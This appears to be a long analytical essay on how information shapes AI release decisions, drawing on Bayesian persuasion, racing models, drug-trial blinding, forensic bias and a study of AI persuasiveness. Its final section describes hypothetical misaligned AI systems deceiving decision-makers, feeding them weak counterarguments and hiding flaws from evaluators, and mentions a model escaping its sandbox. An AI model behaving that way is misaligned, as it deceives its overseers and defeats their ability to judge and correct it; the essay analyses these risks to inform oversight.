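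A weak test can still do damage if its result is reassuring. This firm expects to gain from releasing the system when the chance of danger is below one in three, but society gains on average only when it is below one in eleven. If the chance starts at 40% and a mediocre test lowers it to 20%, the firm switches from withholding the system to releasing it, and everyone else would have preferred that it never saw the result. Better tests would deal with this problem without keeping anyone ignorant, and so would making the firm bear more of the harm. In the table, a firm that expected to bear more than 34 of the 50 would withhold the system in every case, informed or not.

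### Ignorance as self-discipline

A person's interests can also conflict over time, so they may benefit from keeping information from their future self. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study a person who decides how much to consume of something that affects their later welfare. The person doesn't know how large the effect is but can find out for free. Their preferences are inconsistent over time. Today's self gives too little weight to later selves and cannot commit them to a plan for consuming or learning.

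Such a person may rationally stop learning. For example, a smoker may have quit because smoking seems, on average, too dangerous. Evidence that the risk is lower might lead them to start again, which would harm their later selves, so they would rather not see it. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium with this kind of strategic ignorance is better for the person's successive selves than the equilibrium in which they learn everything.

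This case has the same structure as the example of the firm with profits of 10 or 28, with the later selves in place of the other people. That firm would never choose ignorance, though, because the information is worth 4 to it, so somebody with a wider or longer view has to impose the restriction. A board might impose it on its executives. If directors worry that the excitement of a launch will distort the company's judgement, they could agree months earlier that nobody deciding on safety will see the sales projections until the decision is made.

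People also use ignorance for the opposite purpose. In an experiment described in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, subjects ate restaurant-style meals and could find out the calorie content for free. About 58% chose not to, and those most at risk from overeating ate significantly more as a result. The proposed explanation is that people avoid facts that would make them feel guilty about indulging.

An executive who would prefer not to know whether a model can help build a weapon is in this second position. A company can describe both kinds of ignorance as discipline, and they may look alike from outside. The best way to tell them apart is probably to see whether the company launches the system without the information. A company that waits until someone has checked loses something by not knowing, while one that launches anyway finds its ignorance convenient.

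### When the launch team chooses the tests

Good's observer learns from nature, which has no stake in the choice, but executives learn about a model from colleagues, some of whom want to launch it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study how far an interested party can sway a fully rational listener without lying or hiding anything.

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. With no investigation, the judge would always acquit. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases.

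The prosecutor can double this. He picks an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, gives a "guilty" result for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge can work out that such a result means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she resolves a tie in the prosecutor's favour). She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

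The judge is no worse off than before, which is consistent with Good's theorem. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right in 70. The evidence changes many verdicts but doesn't make her right more often, because all the benefit goes to the prosecutor.

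The same thing can happen with the release decision in Good's setting, where a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous and executives will approve a release if that chance falls to one in eleven. A team that wants to launch would choose a test that never flags a safe system and catches only 60% of dangerous ones. All the safe systems (80% of the total) and the remaining dangerous ones (8%) then pass. Exactly one in eleven of the systems that pass is dangerous, so the executives approve them all. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 0, the same as if they had refused every release without a test.

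| Test | Chance of release | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Value to the executives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Catches 90% of dangerous systems, flags 10% of safe ones | 74% | 2% | 5.2 |
| Launch team's choice: catches 60%, flags no safe ones | 88% | 8% | 0 |
| Perfect | 80% | 0% | 8 |

The team's test might well seem the better of the two imperfect tests because it produces no false alarms. The team only has to prefer tests that a safe model is sure to pass and put less effort into adding hard ones, and it can do both without falsifying any results.

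Controlling when the testing stops can work just as well. Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss an earlier paper by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo about someone who controls a stream of small, honest signals. Suppose the launch team can keep adding such tests until the chance of danger drops to one in eleven. Honest evidence must leave the average probability at its starting value of 20%, so nearly 88% of systems will eventually reach the target. The team may therefore be telling the truth when it says, "We ran more tests until we were confident," even though the process was biased.

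People in many organisations probably lobby decision-makers by choosing which experiments to run. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara note that lobbying often takes this form, and mention a drug company choosing its initial animal tests.

The launch team benefits from testing only if the executives would otherwise refuse to release the system. If the chance of danger started at 5%, the executives would release it untested, so the team would prefer no tests. A rule that requires testing deals with that case. When the executives would refuse by default, the rule has to cover who picks the tests.

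The executives could also commit to a stricter standard than they would apply on the day of the decision. Suppose they announce that they will release a system only if the chance of danger is at most 1%, and the team believes them. The team's best test now has to catch 96% of dangerous systems. The team still gets its launch 81% of the time, and the value to the executives rises from 0 to about 7.2. But the executives have to keep their word, even though a 5% chance of danger would look worth taking on the day. The standard also has to be achievable. If the 90% test were the best available, a pass would leave a 2.7% chance of danger, and a 1% limit would block every release.

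All this assumes an unusually well-informed listener who understands how the information they receive was generated, as Kamenica (2019) stresses in a later review. An executive who doesn't know that the launch team chose the tests will do worse than the judge. If the team's test caught only 20% of dangerous systems and the executives believed it caught 90%, the releases they approved would be worth 8 − 16 = −8. Persuasion is therefore a reason to tell decision-makers more about the tests, including which ones were considered and dropped. Unlike the judge in the example, OpenAI's advisory group can ask for more evidence, but it has to know what is missing first.

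### Racing with and without information

A company's rivals also react to what they learn. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and found that knowing more could make all of them less safe.

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

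The maximum μ shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 1, a team with no capability can match the most capable team by dropping every precaution, if that team drops none. When μ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how *n* teams would behave if each made its best response to the others, under three assumptions about what they know:

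- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, since they are unlikely to win without them.
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With a small lead it drops almost all its precautions to stay in front.

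Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

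The race is never more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know more. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' adds to the danger when enmity is high or capability matters a great deal, and reduces it when both are low. Two strong teams with similar capability are enough to produce a reckless winner when all capabilities are known, whereas if each team knows only its own, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as capability matters more (a larger μ).

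This is consistent with Good's argument. Any single team would gain from learning more if its rivals' behaviour stayed fixed. But all the teams learn and adjust, and each cuts its precautions in response to the others cutting theirs.

The result is not a good argument against capability evaluations, even though companies use them to learn how capable their own systems are. In the model, a team already knows exactly how much danger each precaution removes and can learn only about its position in the race. AI companies run evaluations largely because they don't know how dangerous their systems are. A company that skipped them would avoid learning whether it was ahead, but it would also have to choose its precautions without knowing how much danger they needed to address.

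The model does give some support to a narrower restriction, keeping news of a rival's progress from the people who judge a system's safety. This would be hard to enforce for long because executives read the newspapers. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much to control what the teams know, and point out that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to agree on a slower pace.

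### When the stronger team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with an element of luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

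where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant. The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger side wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners, because a small gain in speed no longer guarantees victory. When luck matters so much that the race is barely decisive, both sides take full precautions whatever they know. As decisiveness rises, the race is at first most dangerous when each side knows only its own capability, because a state that thinks it is behind will gamble. Openness about capabilities removes the fear of being behind when the real gap is large, and when the gap is small, neither side gains enough from recklessness to justify the risk. Openness becomes the most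 dangerous condition only in a highly decisive race. With the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for their main illustration (enmity 0.9, μ = 1.44), the switch comes at a decisiveness of *m* = 6.

If two rivals are evenly matched at *m* = 6 and one accepts an extra ten-percentage-point chance of disaster, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 65%. Under these assumptions, secrecy between rivals is safer only if cutting corners raises the chance of winning by at least that much. Skipping a round of safety tests might bring a launch forward by some weeks, but I doubt that this is enough today. It might be if AI systems began to speed up their own development, so that a few weeks' lead grew into a large one.

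Openness can also add little risk. At the same enmity and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe a race of unlimited decisiveness, give a risk of about 49.5% whether or not the rivals know each other's capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that it was far behind. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Americans might have felt less need to hurry if they had known the truth. In the second case, knowing more had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed that a close rival had pulled ahead, which set off the space race. South Africa avoided provoking a race by hiding its nuclear weapons, while countries such as Argentina and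 Brazil knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and chose not to compete.

These cases show that each effect is possible, but not how common it is, because there is one case for each combination of openness and gap. They also provide more evidence about how fast states built things than about whether those states neglected safety.

Two further results are relevant to AI companies. First, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, because each side then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This possibility seems realistic for AI, where a company can lose control of a model during internal deployment without winning the race. Second, a side that cares less about disasters makes its opponent less careful too.

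It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low for novel research and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Decisiveness may therefore be high for language models, since each is largely an iteration of the last, but being first with one has rarely kept a company ahead for long. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively favour openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single theoretical model, including theirs.

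### Christiano's case for sharing capability information

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to worries of this kind in 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He had helped to set up ARC Evals, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. He wanted it to publish more of its tasks, results and judgements of what systems do well and badly, along with some details of how to build AI agents when these are hard to separate from the results. He accepted that this could speed up AI development by attracting investment or showing researchers what to fix, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times larger than this harm.

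He expects the benefits to come from correcting underestimates. Developers who underrate their own systems will spend too little on securing them. They may also trust precautions that don't work, for example because they wrongly assume a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and clear evidence makes a reckless policy harder to defend. He thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

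He gives several reasons to think the acceleration does less harm than people fear. The companies pushing hardest were already short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would add little. Faster progress now also uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise make later. He guesses that speeding up AI agents by a day now slows later progress by about half a day, when a day might be worth twice as much because the systems are more dangerous and more people are working on safety. On those figures the later delay roughly offsets the acceleration, though he says he would accept any estimate of the delay from 0 to 0.9 days.

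His most important reason is that people who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do. Published results mainly inform people outside the field, and have the least effect on those most responsible for speeding up progress. If he is right, publishing a test result informs officials and other outsiders much more than it informs the developers racing each other.

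Christiano did not claim to have a complete argument, and his numbers are guesses. He admitted that it might look suspicious that so many considerations favoured the project he had encouraged, but said he had encouraged it because of them. He also expected dangerous capabilities to become clearer over time anyway, which would make each new publication less valuable. His argument about investment depends on conditions in 2023, and it supports sharing results and assessments but doesn't extend to working attack code.

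His disagreement with the racing models is partly about who receives the information. In both models, only competitors learn anything, and they can respond only by racing harder or less hard. Neither model includes a regulator who could slow both sides down or a board that could refuse a release. Informing people who have that kind of power could reduce the danger even in a highly decisive race, if they use it.

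## What has blinding done for judgement in other fields?

Good's theorem assumes someone who gives every fact its proper weight. Real people often can't do this even when they try, so drug trials, forensic laboratories and courts keep some true information from the people who make judgements. Their experience shows which facts a company might safely withhold from the people who judge an AI system's risks.

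### How a drug trial keeps its own results secret

A large drug trial can run for years, and somebody has to check the results along the way so that the trial can be stopped if the drug is evidently killing patients. But if the sponsor (the company responsible for the trial) or the doctors running it see early results, they may treat patients differently or adjust the analysis to get the result they want. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health recommended giving the job to a formal committee that included outside experts. This is now called a data monitoring committee, and it is often the only group that sees how the treatments compare before the trial ends.

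*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, FDA, describes the procedure. The guidance would replace a 2006 version, and its recommendations are not binding. Committee members should not help design or run the trial, and should have no significant financial tie to the sponsor beyond their pay for serving. A statistician, ideally from outside the sponsor, compares the treatment groups for the committee and has no say in changes to the trial.

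The committee usually meets in two sessions. In the open session, the sponsor and the trial's doctors can discuss recruitment, dropouts and the quality of the data. In the closed session, only the members and the statistician are present, and they compare the patients on the drug with those on the placebo. The FDA considers this comparison unsafe to share even if the groups are labelled "A" and "B".

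Afterwards the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. If it wants no change, its report can be a single sentence saying so. If it wants a change, it gives its reasons and the minimum data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. At a public meeting held by the FDA (2001), one speaker recommended similarly limiting what sponsors are told when they ask for interim data. For example, a sponsor that wants to know whether its trial has a 60% chance of success needs only a yes or no.

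Early results are easy to misread. If statisticians check a trial of a useless drug at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% significance level each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The committee therefore follows stopping rules agreed in advance, and recommends stopping a trial early for success only when the evidence is compelling. It also sees benefits and harms together, because a side effect that would rule out a mild painkiller may be acceptable in a drug that prevents deaths.

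The FDA gives another reason for keeping interim results from the sponsor. Suppose that halfway through the trial, research elsewhere suggests that similar drugs cause strokes, and the sponsor wants to start counting strokes. If it hasn't seen the interim results, it can make that change without giving critics reason to suspect it did so to favor its drug.

### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial shows what can happen when early results get out. It tested Contrave, an obesity drug developed by the company Orexigen that combines naltrexone and bupropion. The FDA required a trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths because the drug slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate.

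*Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports what the trial found before it ended early. The trial randomly assigned 8,910 patients to the drug or a placebo and was to run until 378 of them had had a major adverse cardiovascular event. The main measure was the hazard ratio, the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on the placebo, so a figure below 1 favours the drug. The FDA would consider approval after about a quarter of the events if the results ruled out a hazard ratio of 2. The trial would then continue in order to rule out a ratio of 1.4.

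This plan required secrecy, but Orexigen needed the early results to apply for approval. A small team was supposed to see them, file the application and have nothing more to do with the trial. The company's business leaders and the trial's academic leaders were to remain blinded until the end.

The committee gave Orexigen the results in November 2013, and they were unexpectedly good, with a hazard ratio of 0.59. Investors who sued the company alleged that more than 100 people with a financial interest in the trial learned the results. Judge Tashima (2018) summarised their allegations in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* without ruling on whether they were true. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014 but said publicly that far too many people knew the results. It would no longer accept the trial as proof that the hazard ratio was below 1.4, although it encouraged Orexigen to finish it.

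Orexigen had meanwhile put the results in a patent application, which became public on 3 March 2015. Its shares rose 32% that day, according to Citeline's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*, and one analyst spoke of a "holy grail". In the trial's 50% analysis, completed the same day, most of the benefit had disappeared.

| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
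| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39–0.90 (95%) |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57–1.34 (99.7%) |
| 64% (when the trial ended) | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65–1.38 (99.7%) |

After the first analysis, 84 patients on the drug had an event, compared with 65 on the placebo (the last row minus the first). A gap of that size could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the drug is harmful, but it also gives no sign that the drug protects patients.

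The headline result, a 41% reduction in risk, was imprecise rather than false, since its confidence interval ran up to 0.90 and so included the later estimate of 0.88. The data also contained a specific reason for doubt. Of the 24 cardiovascular deaths at that point, 13 were among patients who had stopped taking their assigned pills, and 12 of those 13 had been assigned the placebo. It's hard to see how the drug could have protected people who were no longer taking it.

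The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it, and on 12 May they released some of the 50% results to correct the impression that the drug protected the heart. Nissen, who chaired the group, said in TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* that they had no choice. The FDA had wanted the trial to continue after the first breach, so a leak doesn't always have to end a trial. But a public claim that the drug prevents heart attacks is harder to work around than a leak inside a company, partly because patients who believe it have a reason to leave the placebo group.

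As a result, nobody learned whether the drug raised cardiovascular risk by as much as 40%, and Nissen and colleagues expected a replacement trial to take at least three or four years. *Cardiovascular safety of fixed-dose extended-release naltrexone/bupropion in clinical practice* has since compared about 12,500 patients who started the drug with a similar number who started another obesity medicine. It found 0.77 events per 1,000 person-years on the drug and 1.03 on the alternative. This is mildly reassuring, but the study was not randomised and compared the drug with another medicine rather than a placebo.

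One allegation in the lawsuit shows how a company can misuse blinding. The investors said that the trial's leaders told Orexigen on 26 March that the benefit had vanished and voted to stop the trial. On 8 May, an Orexigen executive told investors that the trial was continuing. Management had already seen the earlier, favourable results, but when the news came out four days later, the company declined to comment because "most of our management team remains blinded to the 50% data".

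LIGHT is well known because its early result faded, so it can't show how often early results mislead. Confidentiality failed at the sponsor, which had a legitimate need for the data and much to gain by spreading them. In an editorial quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty warned that repeated breaches might force the FDA to require full safety studies before approval.

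### Fingerprint examiners and the Madrid bombing

Early trial results are relevant but premature. A forensic examiner, by contrast, may learn facts that are irrelevant to the task, such as that the suspect has confessed.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested whether contextual information changes what experts conclude. They recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at some point in the following year without knowing when. For each examiner, they took from the archives a pair of prints, one from a crime scene and one from a suspect, that the examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

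A colleague then gave each examiner the pair as if it were ordinary work, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. That error, notorious among examiners, had led to the arrest of an innocent man. The colleague told the examiners to ignore this background and judge only the prints, and set no time limit.

Only one of the five still called the prints a match. Three said they definitely didn't match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

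The study tested only five examiners, four of whom changed their answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the share who would change their minds runs from about 28% to 99%. It had no control group that re-examined old prints without a misleading story, so some of the examiners might have changed their answers anyway. Dror and colleagues acknowledge that the story was unusually strong. It pushed examiners towards missing a true match, so the study doesn't directly show that context leads them to wrongly match a print to an innocent person. Context seems to affect fingerprint specialists less than laypeople, and its main effect on specialists may be to make them more cautious. Still, experienced examiners in this study changed their answers after being explicitly told to ignore the story.

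### Why a relevant fact can still bias an expert

The examiners' reaction was reasonable. If the FBI really had admitted that a pair of prints came from different people, that would be excellent evidence that they didn't match. But a court wants the examiner's opinion as a separate piece of evidence, which it can combine with everything else it knows. If the examiner has already taken the other evidence into account, the court ends up counting that evidence twice.

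Suppose the other evidence in a case puts the odds that the suspect left the print at 4 to 1, and an uninfluenced comparison would multiply those odds by 10. The court should arrive at 40 to 1, or a 1 in 41 chance that someone else left the print. If the examiner has heard the other evidence and lets it strengthen the finding, the comparison may appear to multiply the odds by 40. The court then arrives at 160 to 1, and the apparent chance of a mistake falls to 1 in 161 without any new evidence.

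Whether information is biasing or relevant therefore depends on the question a person has been asked. A fingerprint examiner should not be told about a suspect's confession, because it is irrelevant to whether two prints have the same ridges, but the court should hear it because it is highly relevant to whether the suspect is guilty.

Sequential unmasking is based on this distinction. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA analysis in 2008, and forensic scientists have since adapted it to other kinds of evidence. The examiner first studies the sample from the crime scene and writes down what it shows, including which parts are too unclear to use. The examiner sees the suspect's sample only after finishing this record. This prevents the examiner from reading a feature into an unclear sample because the suspect's sample has one there. A case manager who knows the whole case decides what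 the examiner needs and when, and withholds facts that the task doesn't require, such as a confession.

The order matters because some information is both necessary and biasing. An examiner has to see the second sample to compare it with the first. But if they describe the first sample in writing before seeing the second, any later change to that description is visible, and a critic can ask what prompted it.

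### Can jurors and judges disregard what they have heard?

Courts also withhold information. American rules of evidence, for example, often keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors. If a witness mentions it anyway, the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it.

In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 experiments, with 8,474 participants in all, on whether jurors ignore evidence when a judge tells them to. Typically, mock jurors consider the same case with or without the inadmissible evidence, and the experimenters compare their verdicts. The evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

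Judges can find it hard to ignore inadmissible information, although they have training that jurors lack and many lawyers assume that they can do it. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave sitting judges hypothetical cases, some containing information that the law required them to ignore. The judges had difficulty disregarding information that included settlement demands, a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege and an alleged rape victim's sexual history, even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

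The judges were better at disregarding a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds to search. They may have succeeded because these are familiar problems with well-developed rules. So experts can sometimes disregard information, but it would be risky to rely on them to do so.

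These experiments show that people find it hard to disregard information once they have heard it. A judge sitting without a jury can't avoid this problem, because the same person rules on the evidence and decides the case. The experiments don't show that using forbidden evidence makes verdicts worse. Courts exclude an unlawful confession to protect the defendant's rights, but the confession may well be true, and a juror who considers a true confession could reach a more accurate verdict.

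### What a company could withhold from the people who judge risk

Blinding seems to work best when the withheld fact doesn't help answer the question or comes too early to be reliable. In drug trials and under sequential unmasking, someone without a stake in the outcome still sees everything and can act on it. In a drug trial, this is the data monitoring committee, which needs access to the results to protect participants.

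To apply this to AI, a company would have to judge how dangerous a system is separately from deciding whether to release it. Revenue is relevant to the release decision but not to the judgement of danger. Several other facts are harder to classify.

| Information | Does it help to show how dangerous release would be? | Could a company withhold it from risk assessors? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue forecast | No | Yes |
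| Planned launch date | Only by showing how much time remains for safeguards | Yes, if assessors can say how much time they need |
| Rivals' launch plans | Very little | Yes, until the assessors have given their finding |
| Models that rivals have already released | Yes, because a danger that already exists elsewhere adds less risk | No |
| Who will get access, and whether the weights will be public | Yes | No |
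| Capability results and the quality of the tests | Yes, they are the main evidence | No |

Drug trials do not support withholding capability results from the people who approve a release. The closest equivalent to that decision is the FDA's approval of a drug, and the FDA had seen the early results when it approved Contrave. Blinding a sponsor also protects the experiment only while it is running, and the sponsor sees the full results at the end.

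A trial's sponsor is a closer parallel to a team that wants to launch a model. A company could let only the evaluators see scores until they have finished a test plan fixed in advance, so that the launch team can't stop the tests when the scores look good. Early scores are also imprecise. A model that completes 6 of 10 hacking tasks might have a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, while completing 60 of 100 would narrow that range to roughly 50% to 70%.

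An alarming early result is different, because waiting for a more precise one could be dangerous. A trial committee can recommend stopping a trial for harm before it finishes, and evaluators who see a model escape its sandbox should likewise tell the executives at once. But if executives know that evaluators report bad news immediately, they can infer from hearing nothing that the evaluators haven't found anything alarming so far.

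How much the launch team can infer from the evaluators' silence depends on how strong the evidence of danger must be before the evaluators report it. In the earlier example of the 90% test, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 2.7%. If the evaluators report every flag, the launch team can infer as much from silence as from a pass. If they report only overwhelming evidence, which appears in, say, 30% of dangerous systems and no safe ones, silence lowers the chance of danger only to about 15%.

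Drug trials use strict thresholds to stop early for success, so observers learn little from a recommendation to continue. A strict alarm for danger is harder to justify because, in this example, it misses 70% of dangerous systems until testing ends. That might be acceptable for a model that stays in a sandbox, but not for one that employees already use. For a model in use, a sensitive alarm is probably better, even though the launch team will learn something when it doesn't go off.

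### Obstacles to blinding inside an AI company

Launch dates are hard to keep secret inside a company, because engineers, marketers and salespeople all work towards them. The leaders on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group probably know the date and the revenue forecast before they see any evidence. The fingerprint and courtroom experiments suggest that telling them to ignore this information would not be enough. Blinding would require assessors who don't already know this information, such as outside specialists or a safety team that doesn't attend planning meetings.

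Blinding also leaves financial incentives in place. The FDA wants committee members to have no significant financial tie to the sponsor, whereas an employee who owns shares in an AI company gains from a successful launch whether or not anyone mentions the date. Hiding the forecast from that employee only removes a reminder of the incentive.

Independent assessors may also know too little. The FDA warns that defining independence too strictly can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, so it lets the sponsor contribute within limits, as in the open sessions. Similarly, the engineers who built an AI model could explain to the assessors how to get the best performance out of it, without mentioning the launch or attending the discussion of what the results mean.

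Where blinding isn't possible, fixing the order in which people see information still helps. If assessors write down their finding before anyone briefs them on the commercial plans, the board can ask why if they later soften it. Executives need the commercial facts for their job, so there is little point in blinding them, but they could read the finding before the commercial forecast.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published procedures contain no rule of this kind. OpenAI's preset test thresholds serve part of the same purpose, because nobody can change them after seeing the score. But the advisory group still has discretion, and an approaching launch date could influence how its members use it without their noticing.

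## Should decision-makers hear the AI system's own arguments?

Decision-makers can also learn about an AI system from the system itself. Evaluators question it, employees work with it during internal deployment, and staff may use it to help write the reports that executives read. An executive can also ask it directly whether it is safe to release. The executive may then find the answer hard to disregard, as jurors do with inadmissible evidence.

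### The system as a witness

A persuasive system could talk decision-makers into releasing it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* illustrates such persuasion with the example of a busy politician whose AI adviser is nearly always right. He once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the system falsely tells him that a longtime human adviser is undermining him. His staff and a think tank seem to confirm it, but they rely on the same system. When he asks for evidence on the other side, the system gives him the weakest counterarguments.

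The politician's trust is reasonable, because believing the system has usually served him well. An executive who has relied on a model through months of internal deployment would have similar reason to trust its assessment of its own safety. But the story is a thought experiment about a system trying to deceive people, and even its author doesn't expect such a system to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

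The opposing view is that the system would be one more adviser with a known interest in the outcome, like the launch teams that executives already listen to. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a rational judge who knows what the prosecutor wants is no worse off for hearing his evidence. Executives could likewise hear the system's arguments and give them less weight because of its interest in the outcome.

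The weak point of this view is its assumption that the speaker's interests are known. A launch team's interests are obvious, but nobody can be sure what goals a model has picked up in training, and safety tests are partly an attempt to find out. The model may have no stake in its release, so executives can't tell how much to discount its arguments.

Decision-makers can still learn something from asking a system about its flaws. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. When evaluators ask whether it has a serious flaw, a dangerous system admits to one 30% of the time, and a safe system wrongly does so 1% of the time. An admission then raises the chance of danger from 20% to 88%, while a denial lowers it only to 15%. Release breaks even at one in eleven, or about 9%, so a denial shouldn't change the decision. If dangerous systems never admitted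 anything, a denial would be worthless. Executives can't rule out that possibility, because AI systems have sometimes hidden mistakes from their users.

People can check some of a system's claims without trusting the system. If a model writes that a test marks correct solutions as wrong, an engineer can look at the test. A rule that hid everything the model wrote from its assessors would also hide these leads.

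### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence on how well AI systems persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

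| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

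In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This may not protect a release decision much, because executives could approve the system before the effect fades. Making them wait between hearing the system's arguments and deciding might help, but we can't tell from a follow-up done months later how much of the effect would fade in a week.

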